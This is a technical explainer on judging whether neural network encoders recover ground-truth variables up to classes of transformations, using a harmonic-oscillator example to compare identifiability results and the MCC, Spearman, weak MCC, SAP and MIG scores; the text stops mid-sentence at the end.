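# Measuring whether a neural network has recovered ground-truth variables, up to a class of transformations

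## What it means to recover a variable up to a class of transformations

Representation learning is the study of how neural networks turn raw input, such as images or sensor readings, into lists of numbers that later computations can use. Training usually doesn't specify what those numbers should stand for. To find out what they do stand for, researchers often generate the training data from a few known quantities, such as the position and velocity of an oscillating mass. They train a network on the generated data alone, then check whether these quantities appear among its internal numbers.

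A network that stores velocity in different units, or with the sign reversed, has surely found velocity. If it instead stores two different blends of position and velocity, it has found something, but it is less clear what. Any claim of recovery therefore has the form "the network recovered the variables up to these changes", and the strength of the claim depends on which changes are allowed. Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which tries to explain many measurements by a few hidden causes. It has recently returned in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside trained networks. In that field, *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) describes a guarantee of recovery as a precondition for reliable interpretation.

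### Variables, codes and the recovery map

Write z = (z₁, …, z_d) for the ground-truth variables, the d known quantities behind the data. A function g turns them into an observation, x = g(z); g may be a program that draws a picture of the oscillator, or a physical sensor. The encoder f is the network, or some part of it. It maps the observation to m numbers ẑ = f(x), the codes. Applying g and then f gives the recovery map,

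h = f∘g, so that ẑ = h(z),

which leads straight from variables to codes. Experimenters seldom have a formula for h. They do have as many pairs (z, ẑ) as they care to generate, and they can study h through those.

The allowed class G is the set of transformations we choose to ignore. In the definition Joshi and colleagues adopt, an encoder recovers the variables up to G if h belongs to G. If G contains only the identity map, the codes must equal the variables. The more maps G contains, the more easily an encoder meets the definition, and the less we learn when it does.

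Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, also require G to be a group, which means that it contains the identity map, the inverse of each of its maps, and the composition of any two. Otherwise, encoder A could match encoder B up to G while B failed to match A. They require h to agree with a member of G only on values that the variables actually take, because training data that contain only gentle swings don't determine what an encoder does with violent ones.

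The definition assumes that there are as many codes as variables. Most real networks have far more codes, so Joshi and colleagues check whether some d of the m codes together meet the definition, and ignore the rest. The same approach covers an encoder that recovers only some of the variables.

Recovery is a property of one trained encoder. A learning problem is identifiable if a theorem guarantees that every optimal solution recovers the variables up to a stated class of transformations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) starts from the strictest version, in which different parameter values of a model always produce different distributions of observations, and uses a simulated coin to show how it can fail. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads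 if the number is zero or above. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and the two cannot be told apart however many times the coin is tossed.

### An oscillator and five encoders

A mass on a spring, in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, is about the simplest physical system with two variables worth recovering. The probability of a state falls off exponentially with its energy, and the energy is the sum of a term in the squared position and a term in the squared velocity. The exponential of a sum is a product, so at any one instant position and velocity are independent, and each follows a normal distribution. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives the standardised position q and velocity v, with joint density

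p(q, v) = (1/2π) exp(−(q² + v²)/2).

The energy is proportional to q² + v². We assume that each observation determines the state, so g is invertible. We can then describe an encoder completely by writing its codes as functions of q and v.

| Encoder | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | −2v | 0.5q |
| Cubed | q³ | v³ |
| Rotated | q cos 30° − v sin 30° | q sin 30° + v cos 30° |
| Twisted, with θ = q² + v² radians | q cos θ − v sin θ | q sin θ + v cos θ |
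| Noise | a random standard normal number | another, independent of the first |

The rescaled encoder swaps the variables, changes their units and flips one sign. In standardised coordinates, an undisturbed oscillator moves around a circle at constant speed, so the rotated encoder's codes are its position and velocity a twelfth of a period earlier.

The twisted encoder also rotates states in the (q, v) plane, but by an angle that grows with the energy of the state. When the mass is at rest at q = 1, 2, 2.5 and 3, the first code is 0.54, −1.31, 2.50 and −2.73. The noise encoder's codes are unrelated to the input, so strictly speaking it has no recovery map and belongs to no class. It is used to measure what score an encoder gets when it has recovered nothing.

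### Why some ambiguity always remains

Suppose a learner has only the observations and the knowledge that the variables behind them are independent. It cannot determine the order of the variables, because nothing in the world puts position before velocity. It cannot determine their units either, because if a variable is doubled and g halves it again before use, the observations stay the same. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that nonlinear rescalings are just as undetectable, because if two variables are independent, then so are any function of one and any function of the other. For example, the cubed codes are as independent as q and v.

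A learner who also knew that both variables are standard normal could rule out the cubed encoder, but not the rotated one. The density p depends on q and v only through q² + v², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. The rotated codes are therefore also independent standard normals. Factor analysts call this the indeterminacy of factor rotation.

Hyvärinen and colleagues review a solution for linear g. If at most one of the variables is normally distributed, the symmetry breaks, and independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods that look for independent hidden variables, recovers them up to order, sign and scale. Loosely, ICA works because a weighted sum of independent variables is closer to normal than the variables are, so the least normal sums are the original variables. It can't separate two normal variables, as in the oscillator, because their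 weighted sums are also normal.

If g can be nonlinear, non-normal variables no longer help either. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if g is unrestricted. A construction that Darmois gave in 1952 shows why. It keeps the first of two observed numbers, x₁, and replaces the second, x₂, with its percentile among all observations that share the same x₁. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so the new number is independent of x₁, and the pair still determines the observation. If independence were the test of a hidden variable, x₁ would qualify, although it is only the reading of the first sensor. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as an independent component. Scrambling x₁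 and x₂ in different ways before applying the construction gives further sets of independent codes. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction works even if the true variables are dependent.

The twisted encoder is a case of the same trouble, and for the oscillator one can check it in a few lines. Start with invertibility. Turning a point about the origin does not change its distance from the origin, so ẑ₁² + ẑ₂² = q² + v². Anyone who holds the codes can compute the angle θ from them and turn the point back, and nothing has gone missing. For the distribution of the codes, use the change-of-variables formula,

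p_ẑ(y) = p(h⁻¹(y)) · |det Dh⁻¹(y)|,

in which Dh⁻¹ is the matrix of partial derivatives of h⁻¹ and its determinant measures how much h⁻¹ stretches or shrinks a small area. The first factor equals p(y), because h⁻¹(y) lies exactly as far from the origin as y does and p depends on nothing else. As for the determinant, in polar coordinates the encoder sends (r, φ) to (r, φ + r²). Each thin ring around the origin turns as a whole, and neighbouring rings slide past one another without changing area, so the determinant is 1. Hence

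p_ẑ(y) = (1/2π) exp(−(y₁² + y₂²)/2),

and the twisted codes are once more independent standard normals. A training objective that rewards independent normal codes and faithful storage of the observation cannot separate them from q and v. Buchholz and colleagues, who credit the idea to Hyvarinen and Pajunen, describe such radius-dependent rotations for variables with a uniform density on a cube, where the turning has to die out before it reaches the walls.

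Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version for disentanglement, which aims for each code to follow a single variable. For any two or more independent variables with a joint density, infinitely many invertible maps h leave their distribution unchanged yet make every output depend on every input, in the sense that all partial derivatives ∂h_i/∂z_j are non-zero almost everywhere. If the variables are normal, a rotation can do this. For other variables, Gresele and colleagues use percentiles to transform each variable into a normal one, rotate the results, and then reverse the transformation.

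Suppose a method has found codes that match z perfectly. The same observations could also have come from true variables h(z), with the generating function changed to compensate. In that case, the same codes would be entangled, meaning that single codes would mix several of the true variables. A method that uses only the observations gives the same codes in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

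The theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the true variables anyway. The theorem rules out recovering them without inductive biases, which are a method's built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others, and these biases have to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the ground-truth labels. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, so the experiment is evidence only about that family of networks.

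Theorists have since found several kinds of extra assumption that restore identifiability. One kind uses time, which Darmois's construction ignores by treating the observations as unrelated draws. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that independent variables with suitable structure over time can be recovered even through a general nonlinear g. (These proofs do not directly cover the oscillator. Its position and velocity are independent at each instant, but not as time series, because velocity is the rate of change of position.) Another kind restricts g. Buchholz and colleagues show that three or more variables, at most one of them normal, can be recovered if g preserves angles locally and meets some mild smoothness conditions. All these results recover the variables only up to certain transformations. The theorem on angle-preserving maps leaves open a shift, a common scale factor, the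 order and the signs. The time-series results leave open the order and a monotone function of each variable.

### The classes, from strict to loose

Six classes cover most of what researchers mean when they report recovery.

| Allowed class | Form of the recovery map | What the codes preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation with rescaling | each code is a non-zero constant times one variable | separate identity of the variables, zero, ratios |
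| Permutation with monotone maps | each code is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of one variable | separate identity, order (possibly reversed) |
| Orthogonal | ẑ = Rz, a rotation or reflection | the zero state, distances and angles between states |
| Affine | ẑ = Az + b, with A invertible | straight lines, parallels, midpoints |
| Invertible within blocks | each block of codes is an invertible function of one block of variables | separate identity of the blocks |
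| Any invertible map | no two states share the same codes | total information only |

The rescaled encoder falls in the strictest of these classes. One of its codes depends only on velocity, is zero exactly when the mass is still, and doubles when the velocity doubles. Only the unit and sign are undetermined. In this case, "the network learned velocity" is about as strong as a claim of this kind can be.

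If each variable may be transformed by its own monotone function, the cubed encoder also qualifies. Velocity still has its own code, and a higher velocity still means a higher code, but equal steps in velocity no longer produce equal steps in the code. The cube maps zero to zero, but other monotone functions, such as the exponential, do not. Buchholz and colleagues admit only functions whose slope is positive everywhere, which excludes the cube because the slope of q³ is zero at q = 0. Joshi and colleagues, however, list a cubed variable among their examples of this class. Requiring only a continuous, strictly monotone function would admit the cube, and the difference between the two requirements does not affect order.

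Orthogonal maps instead lose the original axes. The rotated codes preserve the distance between any two states, and the energy is still ẑ₁² + ẑ₂², but neither code is velocity.

An affine map may also stretch, shear and shift that plane, so it need not preserve distances or the zero point. Each variable can still be written as a weighted sum of the codes plus a constant, and "the network learned velocity" now means that some such sum gives velocity. This claim can be false, as it is for the cubed and twisted encoders, but it doesn't single out velocity, because if it holds for position and velocity, it also holds for any weighted sum of the two.

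When the variables fall into natural groups, one might ask only for recovery up to blocks. For a picture of two oscillators, this means that the codes for the left one do not mix with those for the right one, but any invertible scrambling of position and velocity within each is acceptable. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) proves guarantees of this kind, for example when each group of variables affects its own separate set of pixels and no group splits into smaller ones with the same property. Such a guarantee is weaker when the blocks are larger, ranging from recovery up to monotone maps when each block holds one variable to recovery up to any invertible map when one block holds them all.

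The twisted encoder meets only that loosest standard. Its codes store the whole state, but so does the raw observation x, so under this standard, saying that a network "learned velocity" means almost nothing.

The table is ordered only roughly from strict to loose. Every rescaling is both monotone and affine, and every orthogonal map is affine. But neither the monotone class nor the affine class contains the other, because the cube is monotone but not affine, and the 30-degree rotation is affine but mixes the variables. Rescalings and orthogonal maps overlap only in reorderings and changes of sign. The block class contains the monotone maps, except for reorderings that would break up a block, and neither it nor the affine class contains the other. Each of the common scores targets one class, so a score suited to affine recovery can be perfect for the rotated encoder and lower for the cubed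 one, while the reverse is true of a score suited to order.

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the transformations that can be applied to their values without losing information. A ratio scale, such as length, permits only multiplication by a positive constant, which preserves statements such as "twice as long". An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, also permits shifting the zero point, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on it. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, permits any increasing function. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, permits any one-to-one relabelling.

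For a single variable, these are the rescaling, affine, monotone and unrestricted classes, each containing the one before, except that Stevens held the sign fixed. Stevens dealt with one scale at a time, so he did not address the mixing of variables. With two or more variables, neither the affine nor the monotone class contains the other, because affine maps can mix position and velocity while monotone maps transform each separately. Monotone maps need not preserve equal intervals, which affine maps preserve along any straight line.

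## The mean correlation coefficient: matching codes to variables one by one

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how close an encoder comes to giving each ground-truth variable, such as position or velocity, its own code. It pairs every variable with a different code, measures how strongly each pair correlates, and averages the results. MCC is a standard check on identifiability theorems in simulated data. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of the separate variables, and R² after alignment where its theory guarantees recovery of only the space they span.

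### Computing the score

Take a sample of pairs (z, ẑ). For every variable z_i and every code ẑ_j, compute the Pearson correlation,

corr(z_i, ẑ_j) = cov(z_i, ẑ_j) / (sd(z_i) · sd(ẑ_j)).

It equals 1 or −1 if the points lie on a sloping straight line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. Drop the signs, since a reversed code is as good as the original. Then choose a code for each variable, never using the same code twice, so that the chosen correlations have the largest possible sum. Dividing that sum by the number of variables gives

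MCC = (1/d) · max_π Σ_i |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|,

where π ranges over all one-to-one assignments of codes to variables.

The choice of assignment needs some care. Suppose the absolute correlations are as follows.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Velocity | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A greedy procedure takes the largest entry first. It assigns code 1 to position, which leaves code 2 for velocity, and the average is (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. The opposite assignment averages 0.6, which is the correct MCC. Matching each variable to the code it correlates with most strongly would give 0.65, but this is not a valid assignment because it uses code 1 twice.

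With two variables we can compare both assignments, but with twenty there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so most implementations use the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column changes the total of every assignment by the same amount, so the best assignment stays the best. In the example, we first subtract each correlation from 0.7, so that the best assignment is the one with the smallest total. The rows become (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6). Subtracting 0.1 from the second row and then 0.1 from the second column leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.4). No entry is negative, so no assignment can have a total below zero, and giving code 2 to position and code 1 to velocity achieves zero. Larger tables may need several more rounds of adjustment.

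If there are more codes than variables, the surplus codes stay unmatched. *CausalVerse* (2025), a set of simulated benchmarks, lists this case separately as "over-complete MCC". It selects the best-matching codes, as many as there are variables, and computes the ordinary score on those.

### How the score came into use

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, divided a time series into segments and trained a network to classify each data point by segment. They assumed that the hidden variables are independent and that their distributions change from segment to segment. They proved that, under further conditions, the network's last hidden layer contains linear mixtures of a fixed function of each variable, which linear ICA can then separate.

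In their simulation with 20 variables, the fixed function was the absolute value, up to sign. A variable that is symmetric around zero doesn't correlate with its own absolute value, so even perfect estimates would have had no correlation with the true variables. Hyvärinen and Morioka therefore applied the function to the true variables first, then averaged the correlations between these transformed variables and the network's estimates. Under their theory, only order, scale and shift remained undetermined after that, and none of the three affects correlation with matching.

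Later papers often skipped this preparation. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* proved recovery up to an invertible function of each variable, but its accompanying experiment correlated the estimates with the original variables after only matching them and flipping signs. A network could therefore recover the variables as fully as the theorem guarantees and still score below 1.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) spelled out the full procedure, including the assignment step. It introduced iVAE, a variational autoencoder that also receives side information such as the segment label. On five simulated variables, iVAE scored above 0.95, while three autoencoders without that information failed to find good estimates. The paper describes MCC as a standard measure in ICA, which suggests the idea is older than 2016, although *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts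 from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) credits Hyvärinen and Morioka with proposing it. The iVAE paper also interprets a high MCC as recovery "up to point-wise transformations". A perfect score does imply that every variable has been recovered at least that well, but an encoder can recover every variable up to a point-wise transformation and still score badly.

### Which transformations leave the score unchanged

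*ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a family of identifiable energy-based models, states the converse. Its appendix says that MCC is invariant to permutations and component-wise transformations because the correlation coefficient is. For the Pearson correlation, this holds only if each transformation is affine (a change of scale and a shift).

When a code is a curved function of its variable, the Pearson score depends on the range of the data as well as on the encoder, as their own example shows. It has two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, and the codes (x₂², x₁²). They argue that the right assignment reveals a perfect correlation, since the variables determine the codes. But if x₁ and x₂ are standard normal, the Pearson correlation between each variable and its square is exactly 0, and so is the MCC. If x₁ and x₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, both are 0.97. The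 formula for the codes is the same in both cases, but a parabola is nearly straight between 0 and 1, while over a range centred on zero it falls and then rises.

*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) notes that a score of exactly 1 implies recovery up to order and scale. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) points out that correlations are insensitive to translation, so we should add a shift unless the variables and codes all have mean zero. The class that Pearson MCC tests is therefore slightly looser than permutation with rescaling. For example, an encoder with the code v + 5 gets a perfect score for velocity, even though that code is not zero when the mass is still.

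The Spearman version replaces every value by its rank in the sample before computing the correlation. An increasing function preserves the ranks and a decreasing one reverses them, so applying any monotone map to a single variable leaves the score unchanged. Joshi and colleagues therefore assign Spearman MCC to the element-wise nonlinear class and Pearson MCC to permutation and rescaling. Spearman MCC still gives a low score when a code is the square of a variable distributed symmetrically around zero. This is correct, because squaring destroys the variable's sign.

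The distinction disappears for variables with only two values, such as the 0-or-1 variables simulated in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022). Any code that depends on just one such variable and separates its two values is an affine function of it, because a straight line passes through any two points.

Correlation can also be replaced by a measure of general dependence. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* mentions the randomised dependence coefficient, which measures the strongest correlation between nonlinear functions of the two quantities. Such a measure can give a code a high score even when the variable can't be recovered from it. For example, the speed |v| would get a high score because it is a function of velocity, but it doesn't show which way the mass is moving.

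### The weak score

Another variant keeps the Pearson correlation but first fits an affine map from the codes to the variables. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families* calls the result the weak MCC, and the score without this alignment the strong MCC. The names follow Khemakhem and colleagues' definitions for pairs of networks, in which "strong" identifiability allows only reordering, rescaling and shifts, while "weak" identifiability allows a general linear map and a shift.

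Khemakhem and colleagues find the map by canonical correlation analysis. This method forms a weighted sum of each set of quantities, with the weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next most strongly correlated pair of sums, and so on. *I Don't Need u* (2021) uses the same method. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) reports both scores.

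The weak MCC is a valid test of affine recovery. But it can't show whether each original code matches a single variable, because the fitted map can unmix the codes before they are compared with the variables. If a paper reports "an MCC of 0.95" without saying whether it aligned the codes first, readers can't tell whether it is claiming a one-to-one match or only affine recovery.

These scores are also useful when the true variables are unknown. Khemakhem and colleagues trained each model 20 times on images, from different random starting points, and computed the MCC between the codes of different runs. A consistently high value means that training is reproducible, as an identifiability theorem predicts, but it doesn't show that the codes match the true variables. If every run produced the rotated encoder of the oscillator, the runs would agree perfectly, but all of them would mix position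 with velocity.

### Scoring the five encoders

Here are the values for the oscillator in the limit of unlimited data.

| Encoder | Pearson (strong) | Spearman | Pearson after affine alignment (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubed | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Rotated | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Twisted | 0.16 | about 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rescaled encoder needs no calculation. For the cubed encoder, we need three averages over a standard normal variable: E[q²] = 1, E[q⁴] = 3 and E[q⁶] = 15. They give

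corr(q, q³) = E[q⁴] / √(E[q²] · E[q⁶]) = 3/√15 ≈ 0.775,

and the same for velocity. Affine alignment does not help, because v³ contains no information about q. If position and velocity were uniform between −1 and 1 instead of normal, the same encoder would score 0.92.

The first code of the rotated encoder, q cos 30° − v sin 30°, has a variance of 1, so its correlations equal its coefficients, 0.87 with position and −0.5 with velocity. The second code has correlations of 0.5 with position and 0.87 with velocity. The best assignment matches the first code to position and the second to velocity, which gives a mean correlation of 0.87. For normal variables, a Pearson correlation of r corresponds to a Spearman correlation of (6/π) arcsin(r/2), so the Spearman score is 0.86.

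The twisted encoder takes a little more work. Let s = q² + v². For our oscillator s follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. The covariance of the second code with position is E[q² sin s + qv cos s]. All directions in the (q, v) plane are equally likely, so q² averages to s/2 at any given s, while qv averages to zero. This leaves ½E[s sin s]. The other three covariances reduce in the same way to this quantity or to ½E[s cos s], apart from signs. A single integral gives both:

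E[s cos s] + i E[s sin s] = ∫₀^∞ ½ s e^(−s/2) e^(is) ds = ½ / (½ − i)² = −0.24 + 0.32i.

So the four absolute correlations are 0.12, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.12, and the best assignment pairs the first code with velocity and the second with position, for an MCC of 0.16. Alignment raises this only to √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20. The Spearman score is higher because ranks give less weight to the largest swings, where the encoder twists most. The twisted encoder scores closer to noise than to a successful encoder on all of these measures, yet its codes determine the state exactly, so a low MCC isn't evidence that a network has discarded the variables.

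*Sparse Shift Autoencoders* argues that MCC is a conservative choice because MCC ≤ R ≤ R², where R is the correlation between a variable and its best linear prediction from all the codes. The first inequality is right, but the second is backwards, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. For the cubed encoder, R² is 0.60, well below the MCC.

### Why 0.87 looks like success

The rotated encoder's average correlation of 0.87 is below 1 only because each code mixes the variables, with a quarter of its variance coming from the wrong one. The encoder has no noise, though most readers would take 0.87 as a good result with some noise in it.

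For encoders that rotate the variables, the MCC scale doesn't start at zero. If we rotate two independent standardised variables by an angle α, the MCC is the larger of |cos α| and |sin α|. Its minimum is about 0.71, at 45 degrees, where both codes are equal blends of the two variables. With four variables, an equal blend can score as low as 0.5, so the meaning of a score depends on the number of variables. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* counts "rotation and sign flip" as trivial in a two-variable illustration, but the only rotations that leave the score unaffected are quarter turns, which just swap the variables and change a sign.

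*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* gives some support for trusting values near 1, because the codes approach a reordered and rescaled copy of the variables as the MCC approaches 1. However, the error shrinks rather slowly. A correlation of r leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance unexplained, which is about 10% at 0.95 and 2% at 0.99. Even at 0.99, the codes of a rotated encoder have a correlation of 0.14 with the wrong variable.

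The Pearson score is also higher for the rotated encoder than for the cubed one. This is the wrong order for anyone who wants separate variables, because the cubed encoder keeps position and velocity apart and the rotated one mixes them. The other two columns of the table distinguish the two encoders, since the cubed one reaches 1 when ranks replace values and the rotated one reaches 1 after alignment.

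Whether mixing does harm depends on how the codes are used. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks to predict several labels and then applied linear ICA to the hidden layer. In their regression experiments, this raised the MCC considerably but left the labels about equally predictable, so the mixed codes had already worked about as well for prediction. Mixing does harm a causal discovery method described by Khemakhem and colleagues, which tests whether individual codes are independent of particular observations. The method works on the true variables but fails on a rotated version of them.

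### What the average can hide

If a network recovers nineteen of twenty variables perfectly and the last not at all, its MCC is 0.95, the same as if it had recovered all twenty with a correlation of 0.95. In general, if the MCC of d variables is M, one of the matched correlations can be as low as 1 − d(1 − M), or zero if that is negative. For the five variables in the iVAE simulation, a score above 0.95 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.75 for each, but for twenty variables the same score guarantees nothing about any single one.

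The matched correlation for velocity, rather than the average, directly shows whether the network learned velocity. The full table of correlations also shows what else the code contains. The average is even less informative when there are fewer codes than variables and the program averages only over matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues show that an encoder can then drop variables and keep a perfect score. Strong correlations among the variables can also inflate the average.

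### Matching and scoring on the same sample

Choosing the best assignment and scoring it on the same data inflates the score, because the maximum picks up chance correlations along with real ones. This bias grows with the number of codes to choose from. It hardly matters for the rotated encoder, where the choice is between 0.87 and 0.5 and any reasonable sample leads to the same assignment. It matters more when the correlations are weak. With 100 samples, the noise encoder scores about 0.10 on average if we match and score on the same data, and about 0.08 if we take the assignment from a separate sample. The second score is still above zero because taking absolute values makes chance correlations of either sign positive. To remove that bias as well, we would have to take the sign of each correlation from the separate sample too.

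For the weak score, it is essential to fit and score on separate samples, because the affine map has many more coefficients to fit. With 50 random codes and 200 samples, a map scored on the same samples used to fit it yields a correlation of about 0.5 with any variable by chance. Khemakhem and colleagues learned the map and the permutation on one half of their test data and computed the scores on the other half, and *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* does the same with its affine map.

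## MIG and SAP: scoring the gap between the best code and the second best

The mean correlation coefficient excludes unmatched codes, so it stays the same if velocity has its own code but also leaks into five surplus codes. Two scores from disentanglement research take such leaks into account. For each ground-truth variable, they measure how much each individual code reveals about it, then subtract the second-best result from the best. Separated attribute predictability (SAP) measures how well a code predicts the variable, and the mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much information the code carries about it.

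### Computing the two gaps

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed SAP. For a continuous variable z_i, fit a straight line that predicts it from one code ẑ_j, and record the R² as S_ij. With a single predictor, R² is just the squared Pearson correlation. If a and b are the best and second-best codes for z_i, then

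SAP = (1/d) Σ_i (S_ia − S_ib).

For a variable with a few discrete values, S_ij is a classification accuracy. In their review *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) fit a decision tree to the code and average its accuracy over the variable's values, so that rare values count as much as common ones. Even a useless code gives an accuracy of 0.5 on a two-valued variable, so a perfect encoder can reach a gap of only 0.5 unless we rescale the accuracy to make chance zero.

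MIG comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. It needs two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a discrete variable, H(z_i) = −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of its values, measures our uncertainty about it. The mutual information I(z_i; ẑ_j) = H(z_i) − H(z_i | ẑ_j) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once we know the code. With natural logarithms, the unit of both is the nat. The score is

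MIG = (1/d) Σ_i [I(z_i; ẑ_a) − I(z_i; ẑ_b)] / H(z_i),

where a and b are now the codes with the most and second-most information about z_i. Dividing by the entropy puts the score between 0 and 1, because no code can remove more uncertainty than there is.

Chen and colleagues worked with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress each observation into a few noisy codes and rebuild it from them. Because the distribution of the noise is known, they could estimate the mutual information directly, drawing 10,000 samples for each value of a variable. Later researchers mostly estimate it by sorting the codes into bins and counting. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) removes the noise by taking the mean of each code, and sorts 10,000 points into 20 bins. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 50 bins for one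 data set and 20 for another. The number of bins is an adjustable setting, although Chen and colleagues had listed independence from such settings as one of MIG's advantages.

### Scoring the oscillator

SAP follows from correlations that we already have. The values are the same for position and velocity.

| Encoder | R² of the best code | R² of the second-best code | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 1 | 0 | 1 |
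| Cubed | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Rotated | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Twisted | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a rotation by an angle α of up to 45 degrees, SAP is cos²α − sin²α = cos 2α. Over that range, SAP falls from 1 to 0 while the MCC falls only to 0.71, so SAP is better for detecting mixing. The cubed encoder also gets a higher SAP than the rotated one, but not a higher Pearson MCC.

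For MIG, we need the mutual information between position and each rotated code. When two quantities are jointly normal, it depends only on R²:

I = −½ ln(1 − R²),

a formula that Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, use to relate the two scores. An R² of 0.75 gives 0.69 nats and an R² of 0.25 gives 0.14 nats, so the gap is 0.55 nats.

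MIG divides this gap by the entropy of the true variable, here position. Position is continuous, so specifying it exactly takes unlimited information, and its entropy is finite only after binning. For narrow bins of width w, the entropy of a standard normal variable is about 1.42 − ln w. Twenty equal bins between −4 and 4 give 2.34 nats, and fifty give 3.25. Binning also slightly reduces the mutual information. The rotated encoder's MIG is about 0.22 with 20 bins and 0.17 with 50, and it tends to zero as the bins get finer. The rescaled encoder scores 1 however many bins we use, because its code always determines the bin.

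At 45 degrees each code explains half the variance of each variable, so both gaps are zero and neither score distinguishes the encoder from noise, even though the rotation can be undone exactly. Chen and colleagues wanted this penalty, and introduced the gap partly because the best code's information alone would penalize rotated codes too little. Carbonneau and colleagues argue instead that a rotated representation still keeps the variables independent, and that a good score should find the rotation that lines the codes up with the variables. The two groups disagree about which transformations to allow. A gap score suits researchers who want each variable in its own code, but not those who accept any orthogonal map.

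For the cubed encoder, a well-estimated MIG is 1 because applying an invertible function to a code does not change its mutual information with position. SAP drops to 0.60 because it fits straight lines. However, equal-width bins can also lower MIG. If position runs from −4 to 4, its cube runs from −64 to 64, and about 94% of the samples land in the two middle bins out of 20. We can then recover little more than the sign of position from the binned code, and MIG falls to about 0.4. Bins with equal numbers of samples would restore it to 1, since cubing keeps the samples in order.

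### One code for everything

MIG and SAP are high when each variable is encoded in a single code, even if that code also encodes other variables. MCC matches each variable to a different code, but MIG and SAP do not, so the same code can be the best one for every variable.

Suppose position and velocity each take the values 0 to 9, independently and with equal probability. Let the first code be 10 × position + velocity, and let the second always be zero. A first code of 47 means position 4 and velocity 7. It determines both variables, the second code reveals nothing about either, and the MIG is 1, although one number holds everything. (Sorting the first code into 20 bins lowers the MIG to 0.65, because the bins show only whether velocity is above or below 5.)

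*FAVAE* (2019), a paper on disentangling sequences, reports that in practice strong regularisation could put all the variables of a simple data set of curved movements into one code, and that MIG then became large. The experimenters excluded such cases by hand.

SAP is harder to inflate by packing several variables into one code when the variables are continuous and uncorrelated. A single code's R² values then add up to at most 1 across the variables, because each variable accounts for a separate share of the code's variance. In the example, the first code's R² values are 0.99 for position and 0.01 for velocity, and SAP is 0.5. If the same variables are treated as categorical, this limit no longer applies, because a large enough decision tree can predict both from the first code.

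Gap scores are also low when an encoder spreads one variable over several codes, even if those codes hold nothing else. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested grouping correlated codes before computing SAP. Carbonneau and colleagues tested the effect with angles. When they stored each angle as two or four identical codes, both scores were 0, because the gap depends only on the two best codes. When they stored an angle θ as cos θ and sin θ, MIG was still 0 but SAP was 0.6, because SAP measures how well a straight line relates each code to the angle. Between 0 and 2π, the sine trends downward and has an R² of 0.61 with the angle, while the cosine falls and rises symmetrically and has an R² of 0.

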